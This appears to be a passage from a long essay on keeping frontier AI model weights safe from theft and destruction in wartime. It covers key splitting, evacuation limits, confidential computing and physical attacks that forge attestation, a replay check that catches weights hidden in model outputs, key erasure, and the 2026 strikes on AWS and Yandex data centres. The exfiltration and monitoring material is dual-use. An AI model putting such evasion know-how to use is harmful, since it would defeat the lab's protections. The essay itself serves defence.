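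His own method uses a curve instead of locks. To require three of five shares, the lab picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key. Say the key is 7 and the parabola is 7 + 3x + 2x². The five custodians receive its heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three points fix a parabola, so any three custodians can work out where it crosses the axis and recover the key. For the first three, the calculation is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

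Two points don't determine the parabola, because one can be drawn through them from any starting height. With ordinary whole numbers, two shares would still reveal something about the key (in this example, the first two show that it is odd). Shamir prevents this by doing the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number. Every possible key is then exactly as likely as it was before the thief saw the two shares, however much computing power the thief has.

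The choice of k and n balances the risk of theft against the risk of lockout. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an enemy seizes each share with probability 0.1 and the owner loses each share with probability 0.2, independently of the other shares.

| Shares needed | Enemy can rebuild the key | Owner is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 10% |
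| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 3.3% |

A three-of-five key scheme is better than a single key on both counts. A four-of-seven scheme is better still, but the lab has to find seven people it trusts and keep track of them through a war.

Requiring every share is very secure, but losing a single share makes the key unrecoverable. This happened in the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers. Three trustees each held part of the key material, all three were needed to decrypt the result, and one lost a private key. The association's announcement, reposted by Gutmann (2025) in *When your security is too secure*, said an "honest but unfortunate human mistake" had made it technically impossible to recover the result. The association cancelled the election and switched to requiring two of three trustees, according to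 Schneier in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. One incident can't establish how often people lose shares, but these were experts in peacetime, so a lab has reason to plan for lost shares as well as kidnapping. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) also observe that human trustees in elections rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. A lab can check whether its own custodians do by having them rebuild the key in regular drills.

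The percentages in the table are again correct only if the risk to each custodian is independent of the risk to the others. If all five custodians live in one city, and a raid or occupation has a 5% chance of giving the enemy all their shares, the enemy's overall chance of rebuilding the key rises from 0.9% to 5.8%. The owner may also lose access in the same event.

Placing two shares in one country, two in a second and one in a third largely removes this problem. A government or army that controls only one of the countries cannot collect the three shares needed to unlock a backup there, and losing any one country leaves at least three shares elsewhere. The drawback is that no office can unlock a backup by itself. If the war also cuts phone and internet links, the custodians may have to travel to meet, so the lab should make sure enough of them can reach the place where it plans to restart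 the model.

Shamir's method also copes well with changes of staff. The lab can issue a share to a new custodian without changing anyone else's, or replace all the shares without changing the key. Replacing them regularly helps because an enemy can't combine an old share with two new ones. But whoever issues a share has to know the curve, which normally means bringing three existing shares together, so the lab has to replace missing custodians while at least three shares are still available. Three former custodians could also still rebuild the key from their old shares if they hadn't destroyed them.

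Shamir suggested giving senior people extra shares. In his example, signing a company's cheques requires three shares, and the president holds three and can therefore sign alone. This would be a mistake for a lab near a war, because an attacker could get the key by kidnapping the president.

A more realistic estimate combines three-of-five key splitting with the earlier example of one working copy and two encrypted backups. The lab loses its model if attackers destroy the working site and either both backups are gone or fewer than three key shares survive. With the invented odds and no shared war, the risk of loss is about 1.9%, and the risk of theft stays at about 2%. Three unencrypted copies would cut the risk of loss to 0.8% but nearly triple the risk of theft.

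### A limit on theft is a limit on evacuation

If a lab has no copy of its weights abroad when war approaches, it has to get one out of the country, and the limit on outgoing data that SL5 requires slows the lab's own transfer as much as a thief's.

If outbound data is limited to one megabyte per second, copying out a finished two-terabyte model takes 23 days, and a ten-terabyte saved version of an unfinished training run takes 116 days. Without the limit, an ordinary 10-gigabit connection could transfer the finished model in less than half an hour.

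The same limit would still let about 5,000 users read the model's answers at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the difference in size between text and bulk data for another purpose. It proposes connections fast enough for a group of chips to answer questions but too slow for them to join a large training run elsewhere.

The 23 days also depend on the size of the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that compressing a model makes it quicker to steal, and a fourfold reduction would cut the time to under six days. A thief may accept the slightly worse model that results. The lab could compress its own copy too, but it would need the exact weights to resume training.

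The two practical remedies are to place a copy abroad in advance or to carry an encrypted drive out under guard when the danger grows. The evacuation of Ukrainian data in 2022 is the best-documented large example of the second. AWS staff met Ukrainian officials on Thursday 24 February, the day of the invasion, and rugged storage devices reached Ukraine through Poland by early Sunday, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*. By the war's fourth month, AWS had moved more than 10 petabytes, which is more than 5,000 times the size of the two-terabyte model. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved four petabytes in less than 45 days, a transfer that would have taken about 127 years at one megabyte per second.

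Tom's Hardware's *Amazon saved over 10PB of vital Ukrainian data using Snowball Edge SSDs* explains that bombing and heavy internet use made it hard to send so much data over the network. One suitcase-sized Snowball Edge can hold up to 80 terabytes, enough for 40 copies of the model, so storage capacity is not the problem for a lab. However, Amazon was describing its own success, and most of Ukraine remained under government control with its western border open. A lab in a small country, or on an island under blockade, may have no route out comparable to the road to Poland.

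Suppose a war that would destroy every site at home has a 5% chance of starting each year, and a courier would get a drive holding the weights out in time 60% of the time. The lab then has a 2% yearly risk of losing the weights this way. If a copy is already abroad and has a 1% chance of being destroyed during the war, the risk falls to 0.05%. The courier would have to succeed 99% of the time to match that, which seems very unlikely because the first strike may come without warning.

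The copy abroad has three drawbacks. Another government may be able to demand it, the lab has to guard it constantly, perhaps through decades of peace, and it goes out of date. A sensible lab would encrypt the copy and split the keys, which deals with much of the first two problems, and send regular updates by courier to deal with the third. One delivery is enough for a finished model, but during a training run, a delivery every two weeks limits the loss to about two weeks of work plus the journey time. The lab also needs access to a dozen or more suitable chips abroad to run the model.

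The courier shouldn't carry any share of the key. Soldiers who stop the car can then take the drive but can't force the courier to unlock it. They may not believe that, so this arrangement protects the weights much better than it protects the courier.

Even a well-planned evacuation of weights can be illegal. Ukrainian law required most government data and some private data to stay on servers inside the country until Parliament changed it about a week before the invasion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). A lab needs to check for similar rules, and for export controls on its weights, while it still has time to apply for permission.

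## How well weights are protected once an enemy holds the building

A lab can send copies of its weights abroad, but whoever captures the building still gets the machines that ran the model. What the captors get from those machines depends mostly on the state of the machines at the time of capture.

| Machines at the moment of capture | What the captors hold | What still protects the weights |
|---|---|---|
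| Switched off, key held abroad | Encrypted disks | The encryption, for as long as the key stays out of reach |
| Switched off, key stored on site | Encrypted disks and the device that holds the key | That device's resistance to tampering |
| Running the model | Unencrypted weights in the memory of the AI chips | Whatever stops a person beside the machine from reading its memory |

A data centre that serves customers has the model weights in use, and so in memory, day and night. Backup generators installed to keep the service running through a power cut will also keep the weights in memory after a raid, and disk encryption doesn't protect them there. Confidential computing is meant to protect data in use, but chipmakers designed it to stop a different kind of attacker from one who holds the building.

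### How confidential computing works

The technology is mainly for customers who rent machines and don't want the cloud company's staff or software to read their data. A lab can use it to run a secret model on someone else's hardware.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each of Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs) has its own key, fused into the silicon at the factory. That key and the fixed circuits around it are the root of trust, which every later check depends on. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, the built-in control software, and runs only firmware that passes. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next restart.

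The next step is to encrypt memory. An AI server has ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as GPUs, and in confidential mode the CPU encrypts what it writes to its memory chips. The server's operating system never has the key, so even an administrator with full control of the software sees only encrypted data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel's and Nvidia's systems together extend this protection by encrypting the links between CPU and GPU and between GPUs.

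Finally, the lab needs proof that all of these protections are switched on. It gets this through attestation, in which the machine's CPU and GPU each produce a report on their own state and sign it with keys that trace back to the manufacturers. The lab, perhaps on another continent, checks the signatures and the software listed, and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights. If someone has altered the software, the report won't match what the lab expects, and the lab doesn't send the key.

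These protections slow models down very little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown from the encrypted link between CPU and GPU at under 7% for a small language model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. One reason, according to the survey, is that designers have favoured low overhead, even where that meant giving up resistance to physical attack.

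According to *CloakLM* (2026), model weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory even in confidential mode. The hardware controls which programs may read them but does not encrypt them, because the chip needs them at high speed every time it runs the model and decrypting them each time would slow it too much. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes this memory as resistant to common physical attack tools. Unencrypted GPU memory can still be hard to attack physically because it shares a package with the processor, which leaves far less wiring exposed than on the removable memory sticks in an ordinary server. But resistance to common tools is weak protection against a state that has just captured thousands of these chips and can destroy hundreds of them while learning how to attack them.

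### What the physical tests broke

In the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that use a small home-made device fitted inside the server. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, using a device that KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros. A group led from Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap, then extended it to newer machines as TEE.fail. Keysight, a maker of test equipment, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the Battering RAM and WireTap devices in its *Security Highlight* (2025).

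| Attack | Protection that failed | Machines affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel's third-generation Xeon servers; AMD servers | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Intel's third-generation Xeon servers | At most about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; Nvidia's attestation, through the CPU | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD's Zen 5 | Under $1,000 |

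Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. Nvidia's confidential mode needs TDX or SEV-SNP on the CPU, so the attack that matters most to an AI lab is *TEE.fail*. In that paper, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the secret keys behind Intel's attestation from machines with every security update installed. Anyone with such a key can sign a false attestation report. The researchers also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI software without protection while still passing the checks.

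Earlier work put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. The new figure is within the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to its weakest class of attacker, the lone amateur. The amateur would still need the skill and have to get into the building.

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) said that physical attacks like Battering RAM and WireTap fall outside what its memory encryption protects against, and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It pointed to an extra integrity setting on newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail then worked on those same generations, and Intel kept its position in its response, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, also because physical attacks are out of scope.

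A company may still act on a flaw it considers out of scope. In December 2025 AMD released updates for another flaw that requires physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places it outside the threat model too. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update. The weakness behind TEE.fail is in the memory encryption hardware, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change it on existing processors. The researchers blame a decision to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, which gave up some of the older design's guarantees. That trade-off was understandable for AI, since 512 megabytes would hold about 0.03% of a two-terabyte model.

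*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains that defence against invasive physical attacks generally comes from whoever hosts the hardware. The makers' position is consistent, and it is fairly reasonable for a cloud customer in a peaceful country, but it makes the design depend on the host's guards and locked doors. After a takeover, the host is the enemy, and nothing in the design replaces those protections. The design never protected availability either, since whoever runs the machine can switch it off.

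Chuang and colleagues report that some users have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure location, or by accepting only processors on an approved list. Neither check can detect that an enemy has taken the building, because the machine is still at the right address with the right serial number. A lab near a front line therefore needs a way to remove a whole site from its list within minutes, and someone outside the country with the authority to do it.

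A forged attestation is most useful to an enemy before the lab knows anything is wrong. KU Leuven gives data-centre maintenance staff as an example of people with enough access to carry out the attack, and says it leaves no trace. A bribed technician could tamper with one machine months before an invasion and get the lab to send it the key. Once soldiers have openly taken the building, the lab will stop sending keys, and the soldiers will be limited to what the machines already contain.

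The lack of traces also matters to a lab that gets its building back, because a server that has spent a week in enemy hands may look untouched and still be unsafe to use. Thiergart and colleagues call for X-ray, material and electrical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. Inspecting every server in a recaptured data centre this way might cost more than replacing them.

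All of this evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers can choose the machine, keep it running and spend months on the attack. A raiding party may find the power off, half the racks crushed and nobody who knows which racks held the model. The tests don't show how often soldiers would bring the right specialists, or how quickly those specialists could work on an unfamiliar AI server. None of the three attacks read a large model's weights out of GPU memory. The tests therefore can't show how likely a raid is to produce a usable copy.

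Published attacks are much better evidence of the least an attacker can do than of the most. If a university group can defeat the CPU's protection for the price of a laptop, a state intelligence service can too. But the absence of a published attack on GPU memory is weak evidence about what such a service can do in private. Outsiders have trouble studying the system, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. I would not rely on it to protect a frontier model for a month in a hostile laboratory.

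### What AI chips still lack

Thiergart and colleagues want an AI chip to protect itself even when an attacker controls the server around it or attacks the chip directly. Current products fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's protections, which TEE.fail defeated. Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Current systems also can't stop someone from leaking the weights through a sequence of individually permitted operations.

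The draft standard calls for chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt their links to other chips, and resist tampering. It permits chips to wipe sensitive data in response to tampering. Such features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will arrive in time. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a full rack of its newer Vera Rubin chips. A larger protected zone helps with large models, but it doesn't by itself make any chip harder to open.

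In peacetime, tamper resistance only has to delay an intruder until the guards arrive, which under the SL5 rules means five or 15 minutes. In an occupied building no guards will come, so the hardware has to resist tampering for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

A more ambitious idea is the secure weight module, which *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) describes as a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computation inside. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request, such as a prompt to answer. Because it would contain so little for an attacker to exploit, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

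Nobody has built a tamper-resistant module for model weights. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in tamper-resistant boxes called hardware security modules, but those contain fairly simple chips. A weight module would need the computing power of a full GPU, which would make it hotter and more expensive. The existing US standard for such boxes wasn't written with the strongest states in mind. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs. The conflicts of interest they disclose mostly concern their advice on audits and standards, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain their cautious timeline for the module.

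Even if a perfect module stopped captors from copying the weights, they could still query the model until someone cut it off, and use the answers to train an imitation. Gekker and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem.

The same difficulty affects schemes that tie weights to particular hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three: decrypting the weights only inside verified hardware, making them work only on a chip with a particular physical fingerprint, and building them permanently into the silicon. All three help against a thief who steals only the file, but a captor also has the matching chips. Weights built into silicon may be the worst choice near a front line, because no one can delete them without destroying the chip.

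### Catching a slow leak

Some attackers would rather leave the lab in control of the building and smuggle the weights out in the model's answers. An intruder who controls the server can change which words the model outputs so that they encode the weights while the text still reads normally.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit how much information an intruder can hide in a model's answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, using randomness generated from a starting number called a seed. A second run with the same seed and prompt should give almost the same answer, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. A separate, trusted server can replay the answers and measure how likely an honest machine would have been to produce each token. The intruder can then hide information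 only in the few places where two honest runs might differ.

The checking server already has the whole answer, so it can process the tokens in parallel, which typically gives three to ten times the throughput of generating them. Tests covered four openly available models. For the largest, with 30 billion weights, the method cut the information an intruder could hide in the output to less than 0.5%. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a server that sends out about one terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

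With outgoing data capped at one megabyte per second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. If the lab also checked all outgoing traffic and the 200-fold slowdown held, the theft would take almost 13 years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

The result needs confirmation on much larger models, and the false-alarm rate is unclear. The paper's abstract gives it as 10⁻², or 1%, but a later passage gives it as 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. A million honest items would produce 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. A security team depleted by call-ups could not investigate 10,000.

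The method also needs a checking server that the attacker doesn't control. It suits a data centre where the lab suspects an insider or a hidden intruder. Soldiers who hold the building can take the machines apart openly, so they have no reason to disguise stolen data as conversation.

### Deleting the key in time

If the lab can't rely on its hardware to protect the weights after capture, it can try to leave nothing readable. Overwriting a two-terabyte file at two gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, and the lab would have to do it for every copy on site. Cryptographic erasure, which destroys the encryption key instead of the data, takes a fraction of a second because the key is only about 32 bytes long.

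Destroying the encryption key protects the weights only if the lab encrypted the data from the beginning and the captors can't find another copy of the key, on a forgotten backup or in an engineer's safe. It doesn't protect weights that are already unencrypted in a running GPU, so the machines also have to shut down for the data in their memory to fade.

In a raid, staff may not have time to give the order to erase. They may be in a shelter, or dead, and the first sign of trouble may be an explosion that cuts the power, leaving the machines unable to carry out an erase command. Engineers can get around this by keeping the key in memory that needs constant power from a small battery, and wiring the case so that opening it breaks the circuit and erases the key without a command. The key is also lost if the battery runs flat.

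*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses memory that wipes itself when someone tampers with it, and enclosures for single devices or whole racks that could delete weights and keys after a breach. It presents these as research directions and says adapting existing enclosures to AI hardware may take substantial work. Unlike a sealed box for keys, an AI rack needs heavy power cables and a lot of cooling, and technicians have to open it regularly to replace parts.

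Remote deletion fails if the enemy cuts the cable before the order arrives. A lab can guard against this by giving the site its key on a lease. The machines delete the key and shut down unless someone abroad renews the lease every few hours, so cutting the cable leads to deletion instead of preventing it. With a one-hour lease, any internet outage longer than an hour stops the service, and such outages may be frequent in a war. A three-day lease would outlast most outages but could give captors three days with running machines. Captors may also find a way to stop the clock that times the lease, because it is inside equipment they hold.

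**False alarms.** Even if a tamper sensor misfires only once in a thousand years on average, a site with 1,000 machines, each with its own sensor, should expect about one false alarm a year. If the yearly chance of a real raid is 1%, that makes about a hundred false alarms for every real one. A nearby war could add more, because a missile that lands down the road can shake the racks, open doors and interrupt the cooling, all of which might trigger a sensor.

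The harm from a false alarm, such as a lorry hitting the wall, depends on where else the key exists. If custodians abroad can rebuild it from their shares, the lab has to restart and perhaps loses a day of service. If the deleted key was the only one, the lab has destroyed its own model. RAND's SL5 measures bar any alternative way of recovering keys, so a lab that followed that rule and also deleted keys automatically could lose its model this way.

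Near a conflict, it is safer to make deletion so easy to recover from that nobody hesitates over it. The site never stores the key permanently, each machine has to request it from abroad after every restart, and any guard can cut the power without asking permission. This is practical for a training site only if it has recent copies elsewhere. An enemy can still keep the model offline by staging scares that take little effort, but the lab can recover from these outages, unlike the theft of a copy.

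## What strikes on data centres and research institutes have destroyed

No public report describes a strike on a data centre leading to stolen model weights. In 2026, drone and missile strikes in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia wrecked buildings, machines and any data that customers had stored nowhere else. The targets were mostly cloud and internet companies, and most of the damage figures come from the companies themselves, which had an incentive to reassure customers. These strikes are still the closest evidence of what an AI lab would lose, because labs run their models in the same kind of building.

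### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran that weekend and killed its supreme leader. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, because its other strikes in the Gulf were fairly precise and a data centre is hard to miss.

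AWS at first blamed the disruption on connectivity and power problems. It confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption, according to The Stack. A customer who relied on AWS's status page could have mistaken the attack for a power cut during that time, so a lab that rents machines near a conflict needs its own source of information about the data centre.

The strikes damaged the structure, interrupted the power supply and, in some cases, led to water damage from firefighting, according to an AWS statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that fire crews shut off the generators as well as the mains while they worked, so backup power couldn't keep those machines running. One advantage for a lab is that losing power also clears the weights from the chips' memory,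 perhaps before looters or soldiers arrive.

The strikes took two of the UAE region's three availability zones offline and disrupted about 60 AWS services, including rented servers, file storage and databases. The ride and delivery app Careem, two payment firms and several large banks reported disruption, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware). The article also reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

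In April, Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). An internal AWS memo described some zones in Dubai and Bahrain as "hard down", meaning completely unavailable, and gave no date for their return (Morales, *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai*). Iran also struck an Oracle data centre in April.

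On 15 September AWS announced which data it had given up trying to restore. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) and Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis* give the details by zone.

| Location | After the first strikes in March | In mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone 1 | Not knocked out | Data recovery still incomplete |
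| UAE, zone 2 | Offline | Data held only there lost for good |
| UAE, zone 3 | Offline | Data recovery still incomplete |
| Bahrain, all zones | One zone without reliable power | Data held only in the region lost for good |

The worst outcome was in Bahrain, where the first attack had been a near miss that cut the power to one zone, so damage on the first day was a poor guide to the final loss. In the first week of March, AWS had advised customers to back up their data and move to other regions. Those in Bahrain had about a month to do so before the April strike. A lab in that position should leave if a neighbouring building is hit, even if its own machines still work.

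AWS acknowledged that the damage was more than its multi-zone services could withstand. It said most customers had resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach, but did not say how many had not.

### Kyiv, then Yandex

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications in mid-September 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank (reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure*).

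Two of the strikes hit office buildings in Kyiv a day apart. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reports that on 25 September a strike damaged a data centre belonging to Datagroup, but the company kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day a strike forced Cosmonova to shut down its data centre, which interrupted broadcasts by several television channels. Two cases aren't enough to establish how much the backup sites mattered, since the second strike may have done more damage.

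*Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that the attacks cut off about 100,000 households and that Ukrainian firms were moving data abroad. The Ukrainian state and the country's largest bank had moved theirs more than four years earlier.

Ukraine had already struck at least one data centre on the Russian side. Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders' Data Center and Airbase* includes a February 2026 photograph of a damaged data centre in Prymorsk. In October Ukraine targeted Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, whose services include search, taxis, payments and cloud computing.

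The first strike hit Yandex's data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, overnight into 8 October and started a fire that halted the whole site. According to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026), Yandex had said in 2021 that the site housed two of its three supercomputers, which it used to train its YandexGPT language model. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the internet monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at around 70% of normal.

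On 9 October drones disabled several modules of a larger data centre in Kaluga, south-west of Moscow. Yandex had designed it for more than 3,800 server racks and 63 megawatts of power, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). On 11 October a third strike took another site, near Vladimir, east of Moscow, completely offline, according to Benson's *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026).

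Yandex's sites were in three towns more than 200 km from one another, much farther apart than Amazon's zones, which lie within about 100 km of each other. Ukraine still hit all three within four days. A lab whose limit on outgoing data made evacuation take 23 days, as in the earlier example, would have sent out only about an eighth of its model between the first strike and the third.

**Spare capacity.** Yandex had drilled for a smaller disaster. It regularly shut down one of its six data centres and shifted the work to the other five, according to BBC reporting that Meduza cites. If the six sites were equal, Yandex would need 20% more machines than the work requires to survive losing any one site, because the other five would have to do everything. It would need twice as many machines as the work requires to survive losing three. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode,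 which one analyst interpreted as having run out of spare capacity.

A company with three sites fares worse by the same calculation. It needs 50% more machines to survive losing one site and three times as many to survive losing two, which very few companies would pay for. If it only needs to keep the data, it can do so far more cheaply by storing a second copy of the files, with no spare processors.

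On 10 November Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in its cloud. It said it could not recover the other 2.84% because equipment was critically damaged and its platform had no backup. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

That article estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, equal in size to 50,000 copies of a two-terabyte model. The loss would be smaller if the 2.84% is a share of the data the strikes affected, as The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes it.

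Yandex's account is believable, even though it had a commercial reason to blame customers who hadn't bought backups, because AWS described the same pattern in the Gulf, where the data permanently lost had been stored in only one place. Yandex has since made backups the default and opened new availability zones at secret locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. By early December it had restored access to 99.99% of files on Yandex Disk, its online storage service, as Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports.

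A few days after the Vladimir strike, Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. An unfinished site may hold no customer data, so the main loss would be future computing capacity.

### What a backup does not bring back

Yandex's supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which US companies can't freely sell to Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have trouble replacing them. Even ordinary equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

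ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) also says in its headline that the strikes derailed AI research. They must have interrupted it, but the lasting effect is harder to judge. Yandex declined to say whether the Sasovo strike had damaged its supercomputers. It then moved all three to a new location within about two weeks of the last strike, which suggests that much of the hardware was still worth moving.

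Recovering the weights therefore doesn't restore a lab's ability to train. A dozen or so chips can run a finished model, but resuming a large training run may take thousands, and others will be looking for chips at the same time. After the strikes, Yandex sent its customers to three competitors for backup capacity, and people in the industry expected prices to rise. A lab can reserve computing power abroad in advance, but it may have to pay for machines that sit idle.

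Moving the machines, as Yandex did, creates a risk of theft. Lorries are much easier to rob than a guarded building, and the disks may still hold weights. A lab should make sure it has a copy elsewhere, then cryptographically erase the disks before loading the servers.

There are other chances to steal data after a strike. Damaged drives are cleared away with the rubble, and engineers in a hurry copy data to any provider with room for it, including unvetted ones. After a fire, it may be impossible to tell a destroyed drive from a missing one. The lack of reported thefts is therefore fairly weak evidence that none took place.

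On 28 September 2026, a Russian drone set fire to a building of the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine in Kyiv. Meduza reports that the fire killed one person and injured three, according to the city's mayor, and that people trapped inside tried to escape through the windows. A telecommunications company has an office nearby, so the academy may not have been the intended target.

A biology or physics laboratory can also lose samples and custom-built instruments that can't be restored from a backup. An AI research office has less property like this. An AI lab can copy its code, notes and experimental results abroad every night and buy new laptops, so the permanent losses from a strike on its office would be almost entirely people and what only they know.

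Data centres need few staff for their size, and the Sasovo fire began at around two in the morning, with no reported injuries. The strike on the academy came during the day, when a research office has most of its staff in one place. Near a conflict, splitting a team across two or three buildings, with no rare skill confined to one of them, may save more than any measure to protect the machines.

### Threats to sites still standing

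After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what Iran's Revolutionary Guard considered legitimate targets. According to RUSI, the list included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Even a sales office that holds no model weights can therefore be a target because of the company it belongs to.

Iran has also explicitly threatened the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi. The original plan covered ten square miles (about 26 square kilometres), about 2,800 times the historical average for a data centre, which the Council on Foreign Relations puts at around 100,000 square feet. A campus that size is almost impossible to hide and expensive to defend. It could also be harder to destroy, provided the buildings don't all depend on the same few substations and cables.

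Tangermann and the Council on Foreign Relations both cite a September 2026 Reuters report that the UAE was revising its plan for the project after the Iranian attacks. The country was also considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The Gulf still has the cheap energy and investment money that attracted AI companies. But in October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

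The Council on Foreign Relations notes that war-risk insurance for such sites has become more expensive. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy this cover separately. It can pay for a new building, but it can't recover a lost training run or the months spent waiting for chips.

A lab can use the price of insurance to gauge the odds of a strike, because an insurer has to estimate them. Suppose an insurer charges 3% of a site's value per year and expects to make a profit. It must then expect to pay out less than 3% a year on average. If a typical successful strike destroys half the site's value, the insurer is assuming that the yearly chance of one is less than 6%. This is only a rough ceiling, because insurers also charge for their own uncertainty and for the risk that one war will damage every building they cover in a city.

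A lab that rents its machines may have no claim against their owner after a strike. On 11 October, the day of the third strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to classify attacks by drones, missiles and other weapons as force majeure (events beyond its control) and disclaimed liability for the consequences. AWS suspended relevant billing for its UAE region, according to Mobile Europe, but server rent is small compared with the value of a frontier model. A lab can check its contract for such terms before it uploads the weights.

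### When the law of war allows an attack

The usual legal definition of a lawful target comes from the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. An object qualifies only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. All other objects are civilian, and under the principle of distinction armies may not attack them.

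Even when a target is lawful, a second rule, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified the Protocol, but these core rules bind them as customary law.

An army's own data centre is a fairly clear target, and one that serves only banks and shops is clearly civilian, but there is disagreement about cloud sites that do both. Some lawyers have argued that the Iranian strikes on AWS were unlawful. RUSI is more cautious because the law allows attacks on dual-use sites under certain conditions, but it doubts that an attacker can apply those conditions to a commercial cloud. Cloud companies don't publish where each customer's work runs, and the work can move between buildings without outsiders noticing.

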